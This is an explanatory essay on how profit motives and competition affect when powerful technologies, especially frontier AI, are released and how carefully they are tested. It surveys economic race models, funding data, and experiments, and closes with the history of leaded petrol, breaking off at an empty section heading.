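# Commercial incentives and competition in the spread of AI and other powerful technologies

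## How profit and competition drive new technology

Companies develop most new technology, and they fund it because they expect to sell it at a profit. They usually have rivals working on something similar, and both the profit motive and the competition affect when a product reaches the public and how much testing it gets first. Chemical firms, carmakers, biotechnology start-ups and the companies that now train large AI models have all had to weigh another year of work against the chance that a competitor would use that year to get ahead. Economists have argued about this problem since at least the 1940s and still disagree about much of it, including whether more competition speeds up invention or slows it down.

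### Who pays for research

Businesses funded an estimated 75% of U.S. research and development (R&D) in 2024 and carried out an estimated 77%, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026). Total R&D spending was estimated at about $993 billion. The business estimates are based on companies' own projections of their spending, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal statistics agency NCSES. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the business share rose from 67% in 2010 to 73% in 2024 (OECD, 2026). This share seems to cover the R&D that businesses carry out, regardless of who funds it, so it is comparable to the U.S. figure of 77%.

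In 1964 the federal government funded 67% of American R&D and business funded 31%, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). Business funding did not overtake federal funding until 1980. The shift came partly from a fall in federal R&D spending, from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022. But business spending tripled as a share of GDP over the same period, from 0.86% to 2.59%, so business would now be the larger funder even if federal spending had stayed at its 1964 share.

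Businesses mostly fund R&D that is close to producing something they can sell. Two thirds of American R&D is experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products, and only 15% is basic research. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, at 40%, but the National Science Board puts the business share at 34%, up from 19% in 2000.

AI has shifted further toward industry than research as a whole. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Industry produced 87 (91.6%), academia produced one, and collaborations and other bodies produced the rest. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research organisation Epoch AI selected the models by hand, using criteria such as record performance or heavy citation, so the percentage describes prominent models, which are the relevant ones here, and not all models. Because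 companies build most of these models, anyone who wants to delay a powerful one will usually have to persuade or compel a company.

### What the developer keeps and what it leaves out

A company that invents something useful rarely keeps all the value, because rivals copy the invention, patents expire, and prices fall. Economists use the word *appropriability* for the share of an invention's value that its developer can keep through patents, secrecy or a head start. AI companies rely heavily on secrecy. By Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

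The best-known estimate of how much of an innovation's value goes to the innovator comes from a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus on what he called Schumpeterian profits, the profits that firms make from innovating. His method starts from an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. At first the innovator can charge close to the old price and keep part of the saving. As competitors catch up, the price falls towards the new cost and the saving passes to customers. The innovator's total profit therefore depends on how much of the saving it captures at the start and how fast that share shrinks. Nordhaus derived equations for this and fitted them to data on the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated an initial share of about 7%, shrinking by around 20% a year, which gives innovators roughly 2.2% of the total value to society. (If future gains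 are discounted at an illustrative 9% a year, the innovator's share is 7% × 9/(9 + 20), or about 2.2%.) A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction.

Nordhaus suggests that people may innovate despite keeping so little of the value they create because they are too optimistic about what they will earn, an idea that Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) picks up. The 2.2% they keep is also an average over an entire economy. Some firms keep far more, and the hope of becoming one of them may motivate the rest.

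The estimate divides up the gains that show in prices, profits and productivity, but it does not subtract harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Economists call such harm a negative *externality*, and the product's price does not reflect it. In October 2016, for example, attackers took over large numbers of badly secured home cameras and video recorders and used them to flood an internet company called Dyn with traffic, which cut many Americans off from Twitter and Netflix for hours. Because the cameras still worked, their owners had little reason to pay extra for better security, and the makers had little reason to provide it.

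When a firm weighs its own profit, it undercounts both the benefits and the harms to others. Undercounting the benefits is a reason to expect too little innovation, or innovation that comes too late, while undercounting the harms is a reason to expect some products to come out too early or with too few precautions. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, and both can be large in the same product.

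The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), applies this reasoning to AI. The series began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and draws on more than 100 experts. The 2026 report lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. Other people bear part of the harm from an accident or misuse, so developers have too little incentive to spend money on prevention, and a developer that takes time for safety risks falling behind its competitors. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the structure of the market in more detail. Training a leading model costs a great deal, and serving one more customer costs little. If the product also improves or becomes more useful as more people use it, an early lead can turn into most of the market, so a developer can lose a lot by releasing a few months late.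 The same edition adds that firms tend to neglect harms that appear long after the decisions that caused them.

In 2025 the evidence for this was mostly theory and analogy, and the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It also gave the counterargument that a company that releases a dangerous model may lose its users' trust, which over a longer period could outweigh the pressure to hurry. But reputation restrains companies best when customers can see who caused the harm, and they often can't. Companies largely set their own limits. Twelve published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary, and that there is no established way to check a developer's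 judgement of acceptable risk before release.

### What rivals do to the timetable

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with market power were the main source of progress. He argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that research is expensive and uncertain, and that large firms, unlike small ones in crowded markets, have the spare profit to pay for it and a good chance of keeping the proceeds. He defended patents, secrecy and even some restrictive business practices on these grounds, comparing them to the brakes on a car, which allow the driver to go faster. But he thought even large firms were under pressure, because a new product from elsewhere might destroy their business.

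Kenneth Arrow reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 1962 paper on the economics of invention. An established firm already earns money from the product a new one would replace, so it gains only the difference in profit. Later economists named this the *replacement effect*.

Suppose an established company earns 60 a year from its current product and would earn 100 from a better one, a gain of 40. A newcomer who could take over the market would gain the full 100, so it has a stronger incentive to hurry. Now suppose the newcomer is ready to launch, which would cut the established company's profit to 10. Launching first is now worth 90 a year to the established company. Of that, 40 comes from the new product being more profitable than the old one, and 50 comes from keeping customers the newcomer would have taken. That 50 is the *contest effect*, the part of the incentive to hurry that comes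 from beating a rival.

Competition also reduces testing. Suppose another year of tests would save a company an expected 70 in recalls, lawsuits and lost reputation. If the delay would cost 40 without a close rival and 90 with one, the company waits in the first case and launches in the second. If the flaw would also do 200 worth of damage to bystanders, the company leaves that out of both calculations unless a court or a law makes it liable. Google was slow to release a chatbot before late 2022 and hurried afterwards, which looks a lot like these two situations. In formal models of such races, finishing first brings a much larger reward, and the conclusions depend heavily on how large that reward is and on who pays for an accident.

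Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom and three colleagues argued in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) that Schumpeter and Arrow can both be right. They followed 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were in each industry, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited most. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their explanation is that close rivals innovate to get ahead of each other, and more competition gives them more reason to do so. Where one firm is already well ahead, the laggards do most of the innovating, and fierce competition reduces the profit they could hope to make by catching up. The first effect dominates when competition is low, and the second when it is high.

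The evidence for this well-known curve is mixed. Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis on American manufacturing firms in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship instead. Patents also measure invention, not release dates or care in testing, so an industry at the top of the curve could still ship its products too early.

Competition can also promote safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), rivalry among the firms that build on an AI provider's system generally raises spending on safety, because those firms bear some of the cost of failures and will pay more for a safer system. The provider may still spend too little. The effect of competition on safety depends a lot on whether customers are the ones harmed when a system fails.

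### Technology that states paid for

Competition can drive the development of powerful technology even without a profit motive. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the US government about $2 billion at the time. The chemical company DuPont designed and built the project's plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and the work continued after that fear had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its own effort, but hardly anyone followed him. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

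The early internet fits Arrow's account better. In the 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, proposed sending messages across a network in small separate blocks, as the internet still does. AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone system and earned its money from a very different kind of network, turned the idea down. The Defense Department's research agency paid for ARPANET, which carried its first message in 1969. The National Science Foundation later funded a national backbone and restricted commercial traffic on it until the 1990s.

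A private developer would have found it hard to charge for GPS, because a satellite signal reaches anyone with a receiver. The Defense Department began the programme in 1973, and for years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, until May 2000. A state can hold a product back for reasons unrelated to sales, although the purpose here was to protect a military advantage, not the public.

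State funding changed who could decide to stop work on these technologies, but it did not make any of them safe, and in the case of the bomb safety was hardly the aim.

### Four views of the same record

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that markets drive progress and that the real danger lies in slowing them down. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. He infers that innovation in a market economy is a sort of philanthropy, since society gets about fifty times what the inventor gets. He also argues that slowing AI will cost lives that AI could have saved. Cafe Hayek, a free-market economics blog, drew a similar lesson from Nordhaus years earlier, saying that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of benefit. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, but his argument should be judged on its merits.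 If nearly all the benefit of an invention goes to other people, they also bear nearly all the loss from a delay. But Nordhaus's figure is an average that measures how the gains are split, so it can't show whether the gains from a particular product exceed the harm it does to outsiders. For most inventions they surely do, but the dispute is about the exceptions.

Other people accept most of this and treat dangerous races as a market failure that rules can correct. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that companies underinvest in safety when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, or when the harm falls on people who never bought it. Product liability law and safety regulation exist to change those incentives, though the three admit in a footnote that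 the actual motives behind regulation are usually more complicated. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making frontier AI companies (those training the most capable models) insure against catastrophe. Insurers would then insist on minimum precautions, which would raise safety standards for every competitor at once. The proposal assumes that insurers can price a kind of disaster that has never happened. It also needs to cover every serious competitor, and Bengio and colleagues warn that firms may move to places with looser rules.

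The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang sees a deeper problem. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he observed that when technology executives warn of a superintelligent machine that wrecks the world in pursuit of one narrow goal, they are describing how their own companies already behave. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism, about how companies will use the technology against people. Askell and her co-authors describe a market defect that a good rule can repair, whereas Chiang thinks the market is doing what its owners want, and that they will resist or evade the rule. His view would not easily explain every dangerous technology, since the Soviet Union built an enormous nuclear arsenal without any shareholders, but it still holds up as a claim about who will use AI, and on whom.

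Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, emphasises the role of states over that of markets. *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) traces the technologies inside the iPhone, including the internet, GPS and the touchscreen, to public funding. She argues that taxpayers carried the early risk while private companies took most of the reward, so the public is entitled to a share of the returns and a say in the direction of research. Her critics reply that public funding for a component does not prove that nobody else would have developed it. Current funding figures also support her case less than those from the 1960s. According to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), the Pentagon must now court the commercial laboratories that it once led.

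Writers on the rivalry between the United States and China also give states the main role, but for a different reason. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026) that protecting American industries' share of world markets through policy is much easier than winning it back later. The OECD finds that China's R&D spending matched or passed America's in 2024 after adjusting for price differences, but was only about half as large at market exchange rates. Either way, a government that regards its companies' lead as a national asset has its own reason to oppose limits that bind those companies but not foreign ones.

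## What models and measurements say about racing and safety

Suppose a firm could spend one more month testing a product before launch. The month would cost it $200 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. One percent of $50 billion is $500 million, so the extra month is well worth it for society as a whole. But if the firm would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the extra testing saves it an expected $50 million, less than the lost sales, so it launches. It would wait if it had to pay for all of the damage and had no rivals.

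If the fully liable firm has a competitor, and a month's delay carries a 5% risk of losing a $10 billion market, the expected cost of waiting rises by $500 million, to $700 million, and the firm launches instead of waiting. The lost $10 billion would only go to the rival, so the month of testing is still worth about as much to society as before, unless the rival's product has the same flaw.

The externality and the contest effect need different remedies. Without a rival, the firm waits once it is liable for 40% of the damage, but with one, a court would have to charge it 1.4 times the damage to make it wait. A rule that makes both firms test for another month removes the risk of losing the market, and fully liable firms would welcome it. But two firms that pay for only a tenth of the damage would lose money under the rule, so they have no reason to agree to it. An industry's own agreement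 to slow down can therefore address the contest effect and leave the externality in place. Most of the models below omit harm to outsiders.

### A patent race with no accidents

Economists first modelled races in order to study patents, where hurrying costs money but harms nobody. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several identical firms want the same invention. Each pays an amount x for research at the start, which buys it a rate of success h(x), roughly the chance per year of making the breakthrough. The first to succeed collects V a year forever, and the others get nothing. If the rivals' success rates add up to a and the interest rate is r, a firm's expected profit is

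(V/r) × h(x) / (h(x) + a + r) − x.

V/r is the value of the prize if it were won today, and the fraction lowers that value to account for the chance of losing and the wait. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm with a success rate of 10% a year and one equal rival has an expected payoff of 40% of V/r. With three such rivals, the expected payoff falls to about 22%.

In Loury's model, each firm spends less on research when it has more rivals, because the research becomes a worse investment. The invention still tends to arrive sooner, because more firms are working on it. Together the firms spend more than would be best for society, since each ignores that its own success makes its rivals' spending worthless. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. In their version, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.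 Even in this simple setting, the effect of more rivals on a firm's spending depends on when it pays for the research.

### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams also choose how safe to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability of avoiding disaster is that team's s. A team gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI turns out safe.

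If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams sets its safety at μ/(n × e), up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams grows, because a team benefits from its own care only if it wins, and more rivals make winning less likely. Safety is also low when μ is small, because skill then matters little and skimping on safety decides the race.

Public information about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. When two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1 know nothing about capabilities, each sets its safety at 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, because with any more the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to almost nothing. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. With five teams, it rises from 80% to 83%. But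 each team in the model chooses only once, so no team can reward a rival's caution or punish its haste, and this greatly influences the effect of information.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and carries a higher risk of catastrophe.

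They also find a critical market size, where size seems to mean the number of firms. Once the market exceeds that size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, published an explanation from Dziuda that a catastrophe hits every firm whether or not it took part, so each may as well try to win. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 60 if there is no catastrophe, that every firm loses 100 if there is one, and that its probability is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, and staying out while a rival wins is worth −40. Every firm would be better off at 0, with nobody building AGI, but if a rival is going to build it, a firm still does better by winning than by staying out.

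This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development, which critics often attribute to hypocrisy or a wish to shut out newcomers. Those motives may also exist, and the model offers no way to distinguish them. The model does complicate a popular proposal to limit developers' access to computing power. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but UChicago Harris reports that where there are few firms, extra resources may also lower the risk, because the firms put some of them into safety. In that case, limiting resources could increase the risk.

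### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can at any moment change how fast they develop their capabilities, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within what that knowledge can handle. Once the leader exceeds that level, a disaster may strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) rises with the size of the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β.

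The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that amount, racing pays better than pacing, and no equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies has the firms pacing forever. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning alone.) A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps growing at its expense. When the hazard exceeds this larger amount, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while whatever its rival did.

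Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the hazard of 0.9 lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off if both paced. But a leader that expects its rival never to slow down will race, because slowing down would earn it about 1.5% less than racing straight away. Pacing holds if each firm expects the other to slow down too, and the firms can enforce it without a government by threatening to race forever after any breach.

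Secrecy weakens that threat. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only at release, after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can react. At intermediate hazards, and if the hazard cannot rise above some ceiling, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found about information, probably because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Developers can evidently adjust their plans within months, so the more recent model seems more accurate on this point.

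The optimistic result depends on several conditions. The model assumes that both firms agree on how large the hazard is, but real developers disagree, and a firm that believes the hazard is low may well race. If the firms start too far beyond the safe level, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost it too much. The model also counts only risks to the firms' own profits as hazards, so it would ignore the harm from a product that slowly poisoned bystanders but left its makers in business.

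### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) calculates how much faster developers go when they race. The model covers the stretch from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three frontier developers chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three. Each month that a dangerous model exists adds to the risk, as does each step up to a more capable model. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk.

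Half of the industry's value goes to the commercial leader. A one-year head start over two rivals that are level with each other raises a developer's chance of becoming that leader from a third to 55%.

| Case in Gan | Computing power used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
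| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap arises because a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it removes much more risk than a common rule would require. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25% a month, which is just the discount rate, the cost of getting paid later. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small.) Racing adds 0.5% because the developer counts only its own third of the losses that its speed inflicts on the industry, and another 7.5% because it might lose the prize by waiting. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

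The contest effect makes up most of that sum, but its share of the difference in catastrophe risk is less clear because it depends on which change comes first. If the contest is removed first, so that speed no longer affects the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. If developers first start counting all the losses their own research causes the industry, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the losses is also much easier to tempt with a prize.

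The externality in this calculation is narrower than the one in the worked example because it covers only the harm that developers do to each other. The common rule also leaves out everyone else, since it maximises the developers' joint payoff. A government that counted the public's losses might want developers to go slower still, although it would also have to count what customers lose by waiting.

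The inputs are judgments, and Gan calls the results illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would choose to put 50% of their computing power into research. The model takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result. The length of the delay depends heavily on another judgment, that a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds. Disagreement about the figure would probably center on this assumption. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, waiting would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anybody down.

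The method fails for some plausible inputs because no strength of contest makes 50% the equilibrium. This happens when the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for that period run from 9 to 18 months. It also happens when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, but those are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher. In these cases the method can't estimate how much the contest contributes, but the developers still race. At very low risk they would exceed 50% even with no prize to win, and over a short period, with the contest at its usual strength, they put the maximum of 95% into research. The method still works at a 25% chance of catastrophe, but even there the contest's average share falls to 44%.

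In Gan's model, voluntary restraint by one developer achieves little. If one of the three slows to 0.06%, the others only cut their research from 50% to 35%, which delays them by about two months under Gan's formula. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one firm's commitment, since in their model rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down after a small cut depends on the size of the prize relative to each developer's other value, and the baseline is exactly at a point where they don't.

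In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three developers would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. This result follows from the assumption that developers choose one research share and stick to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a breach and retaliate, and they would not race forever anyway if the hazard were high enough. Whether developers can notice each other speeding up within weeks or only after a year therefore seems to matter more than most of the other differences between the models' assumptions.

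Risk also rises with the number of competitors. Two developers would use 11% of their computing power for research and carry a 53% risk, while four or five would use the 95% maximum and carry an 81% risk. Developers who immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would face the full danger of what it contributed. But in practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

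Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It might lead to more safety work, but if every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also race harder, putting all their remaining computing power into research. The risk would fall to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. This analysis is somewhat incomplete because the model has no way for an audit to delay a launch. An auditor whose objections delay a release limits speed in practice, even if the agreement doesn't cover speed. The Accord's auditors may or may not have that much influence.

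### When customers pay for safety

The contest effect can also favour safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, it does so among the firms that build on a provider's system. The paper's example is competing travel agencies with booking chatbots. An agency bears the cost when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

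An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes business from the others. Suppose two agencies sell partly interchangeable services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), each with a cost of 0.4 per sale, and the keenest customer would pay about 1. If one agency cuts its cost to 0.3, the paper's formula gives a 49% rise in its profit, before paying for the training, and an 11% fall in its rival's. Each agency ignores its rival's loss when setting its own budget, so both spend more on safety than they would if they set their budgets jointly. Gan's developers spend more on speed for the same reason.

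The provider's incentive is weaker because its training makes every agency's product safer, but it gets only the share of the benefit it can bargain for. In the model, a legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

These findings are consistent with the race models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, and the firms it models pay for their own accidents. A travel agency has no such reason to spend money preventing harm to strangers. Where customers prefer leniency, as motorists do at an emissions test, competition makes outcomes worse.

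### Evidence from a game and from protein structures

Data on real races are scarce, and experiments can offer only small stakes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paired as rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, compared with about one or two units for an ordinary round. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%,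 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The data did not support the main predictions that the two researchers had registered in advance. People facing a 90% maximum risk chose unsafe development about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The 10% group, which joined later, seems to have taken more risks, although one figure caption in the paper contradicts the regressions and the discussion on this point.

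The opponent's behavior did seem to matter. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just made one. This result is exploratory, and it shrinks to about 1.3 times, just short of statistical significance, in a model that allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead went with fewer unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but the relationship tended to reverse when a participant had just made an unsafe choice. The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made people reckless. It does suggest that people in a race pay more attention to each other than to the size of the risk, which fits the situation in Fudenberg and Koh where each firm does what it expects the other to do.

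Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found better evidence in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom* (2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that has collected these structures since 1971. The archive records when a team gathered its data and submitted the finished structure, which shows how long the work took. It also contains objective measures of quality, such as how finely the structure is resolved and how well it fits data that the team held back as a check.

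Hill and Stein couldn't assign competition at random, so they used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention it would attract. The more promising proteins drew more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures. Those proteins might also be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality but would hardly explain the speed. The link between a protein's promise and hurried, poorer work was much weaker among structures from large publicly funded consortia, whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. Hill and Stein put the cost of bringing the rushed structures up to standard at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened. That estimate measures wasted research effort, so it doesn't show how racing affects public safety.

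In a companion study, the two economists examined teams that lost such a race. The losers still usually published, and their papers received only about a fifth fewer citations than the winners' papers. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a much larger penalty. If AI developers similarly overestimate how much they lose by coming second, they are racing harder than the actual rewards justify.

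## Leaded petrol and CFCs: two profitable chemicals and how they were withdrawn

Most of the race models leave out harm to outsiders, who bore nearly all the harm from leaded petrol and from CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. General Motors' laboratories developed both products in the 1920s, and the engineer Thomas Midgley played a leading part in each. American refiners kept selling leaded petrol for more than sixty years after scientists first warned against it. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, took fourteen years from the first scientific paper on their danger to announce that it would stop making them.

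### A cure for engine knock

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark lights it. Squeezing harder gets more power out of each gallon, but past a certain point some of the mixture explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly. This causes a rattling noise called knock, wastes power and damages the engine. Knock grew worse in the 1910s because petrol quality fell as refiners stretched each barrel of crude oil to supply more cars. According to a GM research history in the ToxicDocs archive, makers of competing ignition systems blamed the noise on a new battery ignition invented by Charles Kettering, which gave him his own reason to find the real cause.

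Midgley began working on knock for Kettering in 1916, and Kettering became GM's head of research three years later. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) gives the most detailed account of what they tried, based on laboratory files that became public in 1991. Some additives, such as ethanol (ordinary alcohol) and benzene, worked only if they made up 10 to 50% of the fuel. Others, such as iodine, worked at a few grams per gallon, but iodine was expensive and corrosive. Aniline worked too, though Midgley doubted that anybody would put up with the smell, and selenium and tellurium smelled worse. In 1921 he pasted a chart of 20 elements onto a board and marked how well each one suppressed knock, and the results pointed towards lead. On 9 December his team tried a liquid compound, tetraethyl lead, and the knocking stopped. Two or three grams per gallon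 were enough, which cost about a penny.

### The patent explanation

According to a popular account, GM chose lead over ethanol because it could patent lead. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* describes the laboratory's work as a highly selective search for a patentable additive, and money certainly mattered. In March 1923 Midgley told Kettering that they could count on at least 20% of the American petrol market, grossing three cents a gallon. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, puts the expected income at about $36 million a year. Standard Oil of New Jersey saw the same opportunity. Its patent attorney, Frank Howard, had already warned that an oil producer with exclusive rights to an anti-knock fuel could dominate the entire market.

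The GM files also contain much evidence against this account. Midgley applied for a patent on a blend of alcohol and petrol in February 1920, almost two years before he tried tetraethyl lead. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* itself mentions more than 40 other GM fuel patents. Supply was also a serious obstacle. GM's chemist T. A. Boyd calculated that replacing petrol with alcohol would take about 46% of the country's foodstuffs. Alcohol could be made from straw or wood instead, but Midgley put the cost at $2 a gallon. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, in an extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, agrees that there was no affordable way to do this on a large scale. Prohibition added to the supply problem, and GM's own laboratory struggled to get alcohol for experiments.

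Kettering and Midgley also kept promoting ethanol after they had found that lead worked as a fuel additive. They expected American oil to run short within a few decades. In the meantime, they thought, lead would let carmakers build high-compression engines that could later switch to alcohol. Midgley was still calling alcohol the fuel of the future in May 1922.

Some of these objections apply mainly to replacing petrol entirely, but a blend with 10 or 20% alcohol would have stopped the knock. On Boyd's figures, a 10% blend would have used less than a twentieth of the food supply, though it would still have needed several times as much industrial alcohol as American distillers made in 1921. So ethanol was a possible alternative, but GM could not have supplied it to every filling station in 1923.

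The patent account seems close to the truth but too narrow. A company could keep much more of the profit from lead than from alcohol, and patents were only part of the reason. A patent on one alcohol recipe would not have been worth much when fuel suppliers in two dozen countries were already mixing alcohol into petrol. Alcohol would also have made up a tenth or more of every gallon, and that money would have gone to farmers and distillers. With tetraethyl lead, one company could supply the few grams needed for each gallon and charge three cents for what cost it less than one.

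GM had a chance at a similar product without the poison. In November 1924 the German chemical group that became IG Farben showed Kettering iron carbonyl, which also worked in small amounts. He cabled home that it was cheap and non-poisonous, and that the Germans wanted half of the saving as profit. His tests then found deposits on the spark plugs and possible engine wear. The Germans denied that it caused wear and began selling it in Europe in 1926. It's hard to tell from the surviving files how much the wear and the profit split each influenced GM's decision.

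### Seventeen deaths and a suspension

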